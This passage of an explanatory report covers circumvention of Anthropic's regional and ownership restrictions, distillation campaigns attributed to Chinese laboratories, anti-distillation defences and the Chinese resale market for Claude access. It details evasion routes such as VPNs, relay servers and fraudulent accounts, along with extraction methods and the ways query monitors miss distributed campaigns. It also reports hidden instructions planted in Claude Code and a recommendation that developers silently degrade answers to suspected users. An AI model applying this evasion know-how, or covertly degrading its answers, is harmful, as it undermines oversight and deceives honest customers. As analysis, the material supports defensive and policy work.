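The Treasury's rule has the force of law, and banks and large companies pay for databases that trace company ownership. Anthropic has to rely on its contract, so a company that hides its parent mostly risks losing its account. Customers must answer reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify their identity and how they use the service, and Anthropic may suspend a customer it reasonably believes to be in breach. Its *Usage Policy* also bars customers from passing access on to anyone the regional rules exclude.

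When Anthropic verifies a business, it asks for a legal name, an address, a registration number and a representative's photo ID. Its instructions don't mention shareholders. The registration number can help identify them, because in Singapore anyone can buy a company profile that names the shareholders. But a shareholder may be another company in a place such as the British Virgin Islands, where outsiders generally can't look up the owners. Since July 2026 Anthropic may ask users of its Free, Pro and Max plans for identity documents, but that change doesn't apply to business subscriptions, according to Techzine (2026).

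In July 2026 the Financial Times reported how Chinese companies had been keeping their access to Claude. Ant, the payments group linked to Alibaba, gave staff corporate Claude accounts tied to its Singapore entity, and ByteDance reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions used through VPNs, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. Other companies bought access through Microsoft's Azure in the name of a Singapore entity, and mainland employees used it over the company's internal network, according to the Russian news site The Insider. These arrangements broke Anthropic's terms but reportedly did not break US or Chinese law.

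A better register search might have caught Ant's Singapore entity, but no register would reveal ByteDance's engineers, who looked like private customers. Anthropic said it works with its partners to find and ban such accounts. One signal it reportedly uses is the time zone set on the user's computer. Singapore and Beijing keep the same time, so the hour alone can't distinguish them. Most computers also store a city name with the time zone, but a careful user can change it in a few seconds.

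### What OpenAI and Google did instead

OpenAI and Google did not copy the rule. A few days after the report on Ant and ByteDance, both confirmed to the Financial Times that they supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of companies it accuses of ties to the Chinese military (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*). They reject the accusation. The sales were legal because US export controls apply to particular entities and places, not to the technology itself, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026).

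OpenAI defended the sales, saying that it offers no direct access in China but lets companies with Chinese owners or managers use its products in places where it can monitor compliance and detect distillation, according to InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026). Google said that its products are available in Singapore and Hong Kong (in Hong Kong, presumably through its cloud platform) under terms that forbid distillation, and admitted that geographic limits alone are easy to evade.

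From 20 November 2026, OpenAI requires approval for model routers and gateways, which connect other people's software to its models. Their operators must meet its safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations, according to EconoTimes. A Chinese-owned company that buys directly from OpenAI in Singapore doesn't need this approval.

### Objections and replies

OpenAI's main objection to a rule like Anthropic's is that nationality alone shouldn't decide a company's access. A Chinese-owned subsidiary that signs up under its own name is easier to monitor than the same people using borrowed accounts, and most of its requests will be ordinary office work. Anthropic would reply that monitoring covers only requests, and that OpenAI can't see what a subsidiary does with the answers or refuse an order from Beijing on its behalf.

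The events of 2026 don't settle this question. In June, OpenAI cut off API users linked to Alibaba whom it suspected of distillation, and told the US government. Its monitoring did detect the suspicious use, but only after the users had received the model's answers. That same month, Anthropic accused Alibaba of copying Claude through thousands of fake accounts, which had got past an ownership rule in place for nine months.

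Sceptics also doubted that the rule would matter much. The Decoder pointed out that China had strong models of its own, such as Qwen and DeepSeek, and argued that Anthropic's restrictions would have a real effect only once American training runs had grown far beyond what Chinese hardware allowed. Alibaba, Ant's affiliate, makes Qwen, and ByteDance has its own models, but their engineers still went to some trouble to use Claude, presumably because they thought it better at programming. The ban therefore did hinder them. It may also have moved some of their work from company accounts to private ones, which Anthropic finds harder to connect with an employer.

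According to 김, in *오픈AI·구글, '美 블랙리스트' 중국 기업에 AI 모델 제공*, Joe Khawam, a lawyer at the Law Reform Institute, has argued that the government should tighten export controls. He wants to stop Chinese laboratories from systematically acquiring the most advanced American AI without paying for the computing, engineering and safety work behind it. A law would also bind OpenAI and Google, so Anthropic would no longer lose customers to them by being strict. But it would replace the companies' own commercial judgement with a licensing system, which usually brings delays.

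Anthropic's announcement called China an "adversarial" nation, and at least one member of its staff objected to this language. Shunyu Yao, a researcher who moved to Google DeepMind soon afterwards, wrote on his blog that he strongly disagreed with the company's statements about China and that they were a large part of why he left. He thought most of his colleagues would disagree too.

Anthropic's rule does not exclude people for their nationality alone. The Geek's *Anthropic не вводила новый запрет на Claude для россиян* (2026) pointed out that a Russian citizen who lives in a supported country and works for an independent local firm may use Claude. The same should hold for a Chinese citizen in Toronto. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reported that in November 2026 some users said Anthropic had closed their accounts after they verified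 their identity with a Chinese passport, while others said they had kept theirs. Identity checks can follow a login from an unsupported region, so Anthropic may have closed the accounts because of the login rather than the passport. Users can appeal, but they have to log in with the banned account to reach Anthropic's form.

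## The distillation campaigns against US models, 2024 to 2026

A company that wants to distill Claude needs a huge number of its answers, so it has to get past the country restriction thousands of times over weeks, while a programmer in Shanghai who wants Claude's help needs only one working account. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each reported distillation campaigns against their models, and three US agencies accused six Chinese companies by name. China's government rejects the accusations. The evidence that the campaigns happened is fairly good, but it is much harder to tell how far they helped the companies behind them.

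### What a distiller collects

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In the original version of distillation, a smaller model learns to match all of those probabilities. Customers of a hosted model don't get to see them, as Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open Olmo models, explains in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026), an article for his newsletter Interconnects. They get only the text, so a copier trains its own model to lower

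loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | the prompt and all earlier tokens)

Here N is the number of tokens in the collected answers, and p is the probability the copier's model gives to the token the stronger model wrote. Each answer is a single draw from the stronger model's probabilities. The copier therefore needs many draws to learn what the full list of probabilities would have shown directly, which is one reason to collect answers on a large scale.

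Final answers are the easiest output to collect, and training a model on pairs of prompts and answers is called supervised fine-tuning. The reasoning behind the answers is more valuable, because a model trained only on final answers to hard problems gets little information about how to solve them. Recent models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers usually hide the full chain for this reason. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes ways to get around this. A copier can demand step-by-step working in the prompt, or submit draft reasoning and ask the model to criticise and improve it.

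Copiers also collect scores from stronger models for use in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes its high-scoring attempts more likely. A program can check a sum or run code against tests, but it can't score a legal memo. For that, a copier can give a stronger model the memo and a marking scheme and ask for a score. A copier that also asks for the reasons behind the score learns how the stronger model judges quality.

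Reinforcement learning also needs tasks, often tens of thousands, and a strong model can write those too. According to Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (2026), good prompts are now often the hardest part of a fine-tuning set to obtain. Frontier Model Forum also describes a method in which a second model learns to distinguish the answers of the copier's model from the stronger model's, and the copier rewards its own model for answers that the second model mistakes for the stronger model's.

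None of these requests is suspicious by itself. A teacher might ask for step-by-step solutions, and a company may well use Claude to grade its customer-service chatbot's replies.

### What the developers reported

Microsoft's security researchers became suspicious in 2024 when they saw people with apparent links to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). In a memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' work, according to the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI wrote that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had been getting around its access restrictions, including by using third-party routers that hid where requests came from. The News International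 reported that employees had also written code to collect outputs automatically. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

Google reported a campaign of about 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare.

Anthropic published the most detailed account on 23 February. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic accused a fourth company, Alibaba, in a letter of 10 June to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the senior members of the Senate Banking Committee. The letter said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to a news report on Euronext's website. Alibaba did not immediately comment. The table gives Anthropic's figures, with the Alibaba targets from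 The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*.

| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | What the requests were after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading by marking scheme, safe answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI, maker of Kimi | over 3.4 million | reasoning and tool use by agents (models that carry out long tasks with software), coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
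| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding by agents, use of several tools together |
| Alibaba, maker of Qwen | over 28.8 million | software engineering, reasoning by agents |

The February campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account. The Alibaba campaign, the largest, averaged about 1,150 per account over 45 days. That is about 26 a day, fewer than many programmers have with a coding assistant, so the average account's usage looked like an ordinary customer's.

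### How Anthropic traced the accounts

Anthropic said it had attributed the February campaigns "with high confidence" using internet addresses, request metadata (technical details sent with each request) and the infrastructure behind the accounts. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

The DeepSeek accounts sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times and shared payment methods, and Anthropic traced them to specific researchers. Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. In MiniMax's case, Anthropic also compared the timing of the requests with the company's public product plans. Anthropic caught that campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

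These details are specific enough that errors would embarrass Anthropic, but the company did not publish its logs. Even *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), a report by the US think tank SCSP, which favours a strong response, labels the counts as company allegations that nobody has independently verified.

The evidence also shows more clearly who sent the requests than what they did with the answers. A Moonshot engineer who used Claude to fix a bug, for example, would break the regional rules without distilling the model. Anthropic said the volume, structure and focus of the prompts differed from normal use, and gave the example of a prompt for a data analyst that arrived in tens of thousands of variations across hundreds of accounts. That looks very much like data collection, but it doesn't establish that all 13 million of MiniMax's exchanges were the same.

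### The September advisory and its dates

In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They named the four companies that Anthropic had accused, plus StepFun and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). They wrote that the six had taken "billions of tokens" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". According to the agencies, the companies used direct API access, cloud providers, aggregators that sell many models through one interface, and resellers known as transfer stations. Their systems switched routes automatically when a developer blocked one. MiniMax also gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, hidden instructions saying it was a MiniMax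 product.

The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy, not just a supplement. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale doesn't show what share of a model's ability came from distillation. Billions of tokens are a small fraction of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, although a token of good reasoning late in training probably improves a model far more than a token of web text.

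The dates in the advisory are a more concrete problem. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025.

| When the source model came out | Models on the agencies' DeepSeek list |
|---|---|
| Before V3 and R1 | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| February to May 2025 | Claude 3.7, previews of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 |
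| July to September 2025 | Grok 4, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Unclear | "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", names that OpenAI never used in exactly that form |

Eight of the twelve models came out too late to have been used to train DeepSeek's original V3 or R1. Grok 4's July release could loosely count as mid-2025, but GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 came out in August and Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September.

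The most likely explanation is loose drafting. DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025 and V3 several times that year, so the agencies may have meant every version of both models and put the end of the period too early. If so, the list could be accurate, but most of it is irrelevant to the version of R1 that alarmed investors in January 2025. The agencies also called DeepSeek's training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That figure comes from DeepSeek's report on V3, which says it excludes earlier research and experiments. Only two of the twelve models on the list were certainly available before V3's release.

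The advisory has similar slips elsewhere. The agencies list Gemini 3 Pro among the sources for MiniMax's M2, but Google released it about three weeks after M2 first came out, so it could have helped only a later version. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had given away for anyone to build on. These slips don't show that the campaigns didn't happen, but they suggest that nobody checked the lists closely before publication, which is a reason for caution about the broader claim that rests on them.

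### How much the copying helped

Anthropic wrote that Chinese laboratories' apparently rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities they extracted from American models. It didn't say how large a part, and would struggle to estimate it, because it can't see what happens to its models' answers after it sends them.

Lambert roughly estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. He thought this was enough to improve a model meaningfully, since the whole fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 was about 20 billion tokens. On the same assumption, Alibaba's operators would have collected roughly 290 to 720 billion.

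The estimate for DeepSeek is only 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, and Lambert called the likely effect on its next model negligible. He suspected the requests came from a small team that most of the company didn't know about. His view of the effect may be slightly too dismissive. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that distilling DeepSeek's own R1 into smaller models takes around 4 billion tokens, close to the top of DeepSeek's range. But DeepSeek split its requests between reasoning, grading and censorship, and nobody has published a count of what it took from OpenAI.

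Epoch AI tried to estimate how much computing power distillation saves. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, so Epoch AI asked whether distillation could make up for a tenfold shortage. The evidence comes mostly from authorised distillation. When DeepSeek trained Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on R1's output, the resulting model scored 62.1% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, against 71.5% for R1. Matching that model's GPQA score by ordinary training would take several times more computing, and matching its score on a set of maths problems would take at least hundreds of times more. Benchmarks that give such different results are a poor guide to general ability. From broader comparisons, Epoch AI guessed, with low confidence, that distillation reduces the computing needed several-fold overall, which would narrow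 a tenfold gap but not close it.

Even that may overstate what a covert campaign could achieve, because DeepSeek had R1's full reasoning to work with, whereas someone collecting from Claude gets summaries or a reconstruction of its reasoning.

Sceptics doubt that distillation matters so much mainly because of reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn largely from its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing, and a company can't buy them from Anthropic. Lambert argues that distillation was more valuable when supervised fine-tuning supplied most of the gain, and that it matters less as companies scale up reinforcement learning. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, had written that distillation now happened during reinforcement learning and was becoming more important. Lambert replied that using the strongest models as graders would be messy and far too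 expensive. He accepts that distillation helps a laboratory enter a field where it is weak, such as research-level physics, although even there the strongest model often isn't the best teacher.

Epoch AI also looked for an indirect sign of copying. Companies that can learn from the leaders should need fewer experiments and so use more of their computing for final training runs. MiniMax's spending fits that pattern and Z.ai's doesn't, but the result is inconclusive because the comparison includes only three companies.

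The gap between the two countries' best models doesn't show how much the campaigns helped, either. SCSP's chart, which uses Epoch AI's index of more than 50 benchmarks, shows the American lead falling from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then growing to about 9 by November 2025. The agencies date several of the campaigns to 2025, the year the gap widened, but it might have widened further without them. SCSP warns that benchmarks alone can't separate the effects of copying from those of China's own engineering.

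A post on the blog Interconnected (unrelated to Lambert's newsletter) predicts that an end to the copying would set laboratories back temporarily. Independent laboratories would suffer most, because large technology companies have their own data. The Jamestown Foundation, a US think tank, finds in Chinese research papers a deliberate effort to distill American models' reasoning, including work by researchers with military ties on avoiding detection. The papers are good evidence of intent, but they don't measure how well the distillation worked.

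Distillation probably helped these models with particular skills, especially agentic coding, but probably doesn't explain most of what they can do. That is far from being "the core" of anyone's strategy, though a company with too few chips would still have good reason to pay for it. Lambert points out that getting access to a blocked API is much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips.

The risk of misuse depends more on which skills the copies gain than on how much they improve overall. Anthropic argues that copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so dangerous abilities spread without them. This reasoning is sound but incomplete. A copier collects answers to coding questions and has no interest in refusals, but it could add safeguards of its own. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can often train safeguards away, whoever added them. In October 2026 Anthropic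 gave the example of Z.ai, which it said had extracted cyber capabilities from American models while developing GLM-5.3. A US government assessment rated that model the most capable open-weight one for cyber work, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* (2026).

The Tribune also reports Anthropic's claim that some queries sent to Moonshot's Kimi models were forwarded to Claude, including one linked to the Chinese military that asked for analysis of surveillance footage. If the claim is right, someone whom Anthropic's country restriction was meant to exclude used Claude without an account, and perhaps without knowing it.

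### China's answer

China's Ministry of Commerce first replied directly in July 2026, after a White House official accused Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model to build Kimi K3. The ministry said the charge had no factual basis and that "many American artificial intelligence enterprises have distilled Chinese models", according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that the ministry denied the distillation while calling it widespread in both countries. Calling the practice widespread makes the denial less convincing, though it doesn't strictly contradict it.

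In a longer reply to the advisory on 9 September, the ministry said that distillation is a neutral technique that everyone uses and that the United States was presenting the commercial interests of a few companies as national security. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) also reported a promise of "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

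The ministry also objected to country restrictions themselves, accusing some US companies of abusing dominant market positions by putting "overly broad geographic restrictions" in their user agreements. It suggested that the distillation charges were meant to justify those terms, according to Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* (2026). The timing gives this some support, since Anthropic gave distillation as a reason for its ownership rule five months before it published any figures, but that doesn't show the figures are false.

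The countercharge that American companies also distill Chinese models may well be true. But DeepSeek published R1 under a licence that expressly allows distillation, so training on its output breaks no rule. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' output to train competing models, and the accounts Anthropic complained about were also fraudulent.

But American companies have done the same to one another. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (2026). Lambert writes that American academics and open-model builders used to worry about the ban on training competing models, but stopped in 2024 because nobody had enforced it against the smaller builders. Many of the companies that now complain also trained on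 text they scraped from the internet, often without asking its writers. Just Security's article calls this an obvious counterargument that any serious treatment has to answer.

American developers are in much the same position as the laboratories they accuse when it comes to taking other people's work without permission. The usual answer is that scraping public pages is different from creating thousands of false accounts. That is true of the deception, but it is a weaker defense of taking the work.

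### Defences, and the honest customers they catch

Since no single request is suspicious, detection has to look for patterns across accounts. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) tested this on simulated campaigns. Monitors that checked one account at a time caught practically none of them. In 86 to 100% of weeks, a monitor that compared many accounts caught the campaigns that collected a training set, with about 2% false alarms. In one set of tests, the campaigns that evaded this monitor kept at most 42% of the gain from copying. Monitoring can therefore make copying less effective even when it doesn't stop it, because it forces copiers to collect less useful data.

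The study also found two limits of the monitor. It reacts to a coordinated shift in topics, so an honest company that tests Claude from ten accounts before buying looks like a distiller. And a campaign that passes on the questions of real users, as Anthropic says Moonshot did, may look statistically identical to ordinary traffic, in which case no monitor that uses only the queries can detect it.

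Developers can share what they find. Anthropic said it was passing technical indicators to other laboratories, cloud providers and authorities, and the agencies recommended pooling internet addresses, domains and timing patterns. Sharing helps against campaigns that are spread across several companies so that none of them sees the whole. But honest customers share VPN exits and office networks with strangers, so if one company wrongly flags an address, a shared list could get them blocked at several. Anthropic also tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because fraudsters used those routes most, so honest students and founders face stricter checks too.

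In October 2026 Anthropic reported that new measures had cut the reasoning tokens distillers extracted by a factor of 10 to 100, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* (2026). The measures include limits on moving reasoning data between accounts, a two-stage classifier that blocks suspicious requests, usage caps, and bans on tens of thousands of accounts. Anthropic said it had turned away significant revenue. The reduction presumably covers only the extraction Anthropic can detect.

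Anthropic put the classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1%. What that means for honest customers depends on how rare distillers are. If p is the share of requests that come from distillers, c the share of those that the classifier catches and f the false-positive rate, then

share of flagged requests that are honest = f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + cp)

Suppose a filter flags 0.1% of honest requests and 90% of requests from distillers. If one request in a hundred comes from a distiller, about 10% of the flagged requests are honest. If only one in ten thousand does, about 92% are. Anthropic has not said what share of requests comes from distillers, but the trillions of tokens it says it turned away suggest that the share wasn't tiny, at least among the traffic it screened. Still, its measures against persistent abusers include charging for blocked queries, so a customer wrongly placed in that group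 could pay for answers they never received.

Another defence is to hide the model's reasoning and show a summary. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) notes that short summaries deprive all users of intermediate steps they could use to check an answer or learn from it. It proposes keeping the content but removing the model's self-talk and reordering its partial conclusions. People can still follow the result, and it disrupted distillation in the paper's tests. Hiding the reasoning may not protect much, however. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a copier that rebuilds approximate reasoning from the summaries and then adds its own reinforcement learning ends up close to one that had the full text.

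As a more aggressive step, the agencies recommended that developers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, and said developers could move these users to a weaker model without telling them, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The milder alterations keep the facts correct but change the style or the steps leading to the answer.

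Rewriting a model's reasoning cut the accuracy of a copy trained on it by up to 61.3% in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), and stronger copies suffered more because they learned the corrupted patterns better. Altered reasoning can also spoil the text for paying users, such as students who want to check the working. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) describes an earlier method that sometimes left the final answer right while the reasoning switched to another language or broke into meaningless fragments.

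A developer can limit the harm of altering answers by doing so only for accounts it suspects. *Let Them Steal* (2026) proposes altering them once a session's suspicion score passes 0.6. In simulations on medical questions, no honest session passed that threshold. But the heaviest honest users, who asked definition questions in quick succession as if cramming for an exam, had 95th-percentile scores as high as 0.57. That margin is narrow, and real medical students may be less predictable than simulated ones.

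A customer whose account Anthropic closes by mistake knows about it and can appeal, whereas one who is given a weaker model without being told may conclude that the product has got worse. The agencies partly addressed this problem by advising developers to inform safety researchers and outside evaluators when they change a model's behaviour, but this advice did not cover ordinary customers. They also said the distillers had "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" for detecting countermeasures. A company with those tools is more likely to notice altered answers than a small firm that has done nothing wrong.

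## The resale market that sells blocked models

The resellers that carried distillers' requests to Claude also serve many more people who mostly want help with their code. These businesses, which Chinese users call transfer stations, run servers outside China, pass each customer's request to Claude or GPT through one of many accounts they control, and return the answer. Customers pay in yuan through WeChat Pay or Alipay and need neither a VPN nor a foreign card, according to Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (2026). Unlike legitimate aggregators such as OpenRouter, which resell access openly and under agreements with the developers, transfer stations exist to get around the developers' rules. They also break China's own licensing rules, though Qian writes that most go unpunished as long as they stay small.

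### Who sells and who buys

Six of about 30 tenants in an ordinary office building in Beijing's university district sell access to Claude and similar models, according to an occupant quoted in The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) cites an unattributed estimate of tens of thousands of such businesses nationwide.

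Team Cymru, a company that tracks internet threats, measured the market more directly by scanning for relay servers. Markovic (2026) reported in *80,000 relay servers help users in China* that the company confirmed 10,867 servers in eight days and later more than 80,000. The increase may reflect longer searching as well as growth. The count also doesn't give the number of sellers, because one business can run many servers, and Qian mentions developers who built a private one to avoid trusting a stranger's.

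Seventeen of the servers sent traffic directly to Anthropic's API, uploading about 81 GB and downloading 1.4 GB. Team Cymru couldn't read the prompts, but said the traffic could be consistent with large-scale automated querying. Programmers using a coding assistant would produce much the same pattern, because the assistant sends the relevant code and the conversation so far with every request and often gets back only a few lines. Someone collecting long chains of reasoning from short questions would download much more.

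Qian lists professors, students, tech workers and hobbyists among the buyers, along with companies that use a station for internal work and app makers who build on one. Some buyers repackage the access and resell it to individuals on the shopping site Taobao. WIRED's reporters met academics and engineers in China who preferred Claude to domestic models for writing code, according to *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* (2026).

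### Why resold access can be so cheap

Transfer stations usually charge about one yuan for usage that costs a dollar at the developer's list price. At roughly seven yuan to the dollar, that is a discount of about 86%. Qian puts the usual discount at 70 to 90%.

Much of the resold access comes from subscriptions, which developers sell at a flat monthly fee alongside API access priced by the token. A heavy user gets far more from a subscription than the same money would buy through the API. For example, if a $200 subscription allowed usage that would cost $2,000 (an invented figure) through the API, a reseller would pay 10 cents per dollar of usage and could sell it at 14 cents for a profit. Resellers also use free trial credits, educational discounts and other people's unused allowances.

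Some of the resold access is stolen. Willison (2026), a programmer who summarised Matt Lenhard's investigation of the market, mentions stolen credit cards and chargebacks, in which the buyer uses the service and then has the bank reverse the payment. Qian couldn't establish what share is stolen.

An operator can also save money by answering with a cheaper model than the one the customer paid for. This is easy because the customer sees only a model's name and a price.

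### An audit of three sellers

The best evidence on how often this happens comes from Zhang and colleagues, who call such services "shadow APIs". They examined the 2,113 papers with published code from two leading AI conferences in 2024, ICLR and ACL. The code for 92 of these papers called a commercial language model, and 21 of those 92 used at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched GitHub for other projects using the same web addresses, looked for new services in those projects, and repeated the search until they found nothing new. This gave them the 17 services and 187 papers. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one service had a valid company registration.

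Between September and December 2025, the researchers tested three popular services, which they labelled A, E and H. They bought access to eight models from each service and sent the same questions to those models and to the developers' official APIs.

The researchers identified the model behind each offer with a fingerprinting tool, which sends a set of chosen questions and compares the answers with those of known models. The fingerprint did not match the advertised model for 11 of the 24 offers. It matched for another three, but their answers were unusually far from the official model's. The tool seems fairly reliable. On test servers where the researchers knew the true model, it raised a false alarm 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions. The researchers also ran a separate statistical test of whether two sets of answers could have come from the same model, and found a difference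 in 40 of 66 comparisons.

| | Seller A | Seller E | Seller H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers with the wrong fingerprint, of 8 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Average loss of accuracy in maths and science, in points | 9.81 | 2.64 | 6.46 |
| Average loss in medicine and law, in points | 16.96 | 15.71 | 14.75 |
| Offers with no warning sign in any test | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Not all of the 11 mismatches look like fraud. In seven, the fingerprint matched a weaker or older model. H's GPT-4o-mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and two sellers seemed to answer requests for DeepSeek's reasoning model with its ordinary one. In the other four, the fingerprint matched a newer or larger model from the same family, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. Giving customers a better model at the same price doesn't cheat them, so these four may be cases where the fingerprinting confused closely related models, or the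 sellers may have sent requests to whichever model their accounts offered.

The tool matched the GPT-5 sold by A and E to GLM-4-9B, another small open-weight model. But the resold model's accuracy on a competition maths test fell by only 2 to 8 points, much less than expected from such a small substitute. The tool can only pick the closest match among the models it covers, so the real substitute was probably stronger.

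The largest loss of accuracy occurred in a model whose fingerprint matched at all three sellers. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's API, but about 37% through each seller. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the sellers had turned off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. The nearly identical scores at three independent sellers suggest a common cause, which could equally be a shared supplier or a setting that cut answers short.

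The researchers found no relation between a seller's price and the loss of accuracy, though with only 24 offers they could have detected only a strong one.

The researchers also sent the official and resold models harmful requests disguised with four known jailbreaks, and scored how harmful the answers were from 0 to 1. Under one jailbreak, Seller A's GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 and the official model scored 0.02, both close to zero. Where the differences were larger, the resold models scored lower. Under another jailbreak, for example, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 and the resold versions about 0.67. A lower score doesn't mean that a seller added protection, because a weaker model may simply write a less useful answer to a harmful question.

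### Papers that relied on resold models

Safety research suffers most from this. A jailbreak tested on the resold Gemini would have appeared much less effective than it was on Google's model, while tests on the resold GPT-5-mini could overstate a jailbreak's effectiveness. Readers can't check for these errors unless the paper names the service. Of the 187 papers, 116 had passed peer review.

The audit doesn't show that the 187 papers are wrong, because Zhang and colleagues tested the services and deliberately avoided repeating studies in order to protect their authors. Many of the papers used older models before the audit began, and a seller can change what it delivers from one week to the next. Authors therefore can't easily defend a paper by testing the seller now, and four of the 17 services have closed. The researchers roughly estimate that repeating 30% of the studies would cost only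 about $115,000 to $140,000, but other papers have already built on the results.

They don't treat using such a service as misconduct, since official access may be unavailable or too expensive. They recommend official access where it exists. Elsewhere, they recommend that researchers check the service before and during a study and give its address in the paper. They also suggest that co-authors in supported countries run the queries and that developers offer academic prices.

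### What the developer can no longer see

Unless the operator of a transfer station has swapped the model, a resold request to Claude still runs on computers that Anthropic chose, and Claude's training to refuse and Anthropic's filters apply to it as to any other request. Qian therefore goes too far in arguing that the operator, and not the developer, controls how the model runs for these customers.

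Resale hides which requests come from the same person. If a customer sends 100 requests in an evening and the reseller spreads them over 50 accounts, each account carries two of them, mixed with dozens of other people's questions about code. A filter can still block a plainly harmful request, but Anthropic can't see that one person asked 100 related questions that each look innocent. Closing an account cuts off everyone who shares it, while the person responsible continues through another. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

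The station's operator can know which customer sent a prompt, because it bills each one. The newest version of the most common software for running a station includes a tool for auditing prompts, but operators have little reason to share what they see with Anthropic. The developer can still treat a whole station as one suspect, which is cruder than judging individual customers but doesn't require knowing who they are. Team Cymru gave the addresses it found to the AI companies, and Anthropic says it works to disrupt such networks.

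### Risks to the buyers

A coding assistant sends parts of a company's software with its requests, so a programmer who uses a transfer station may be giving an employer's code to a stranger. In June 2026, China's Ministry of State Security warned that some operators store data without adequate encryption and might leak or sell it (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*). The danger to customers is real, though the ministry also has its own reason to discourage the trade, because it worries about Chinese data leaving the country.

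Customers' conversations may be worth more to resellers than the fees. Several Chinese developers have said that resellers use cheap access to attract customers and profit from the customers' logs, which contain real engineering problems with Claude's solutions and are good material for training another model. Qian calls the systematic sale of logs unverified, but she found datasets of Claude's reasoning with no clear source on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. She also reports warnings in China that what customers type could be used for fraud and blackmail.

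Buyers can also lose money when a station keeps switching accounts. Developers normally charge much less for text they have recently processed, but switching accounts loses this discount, so a long coding session uses up credit faster. Okta, which sells login software, points out that a developer's crackdown can also cut buyers off in the middle of their work.

### Identity checks and limits on subscriptions

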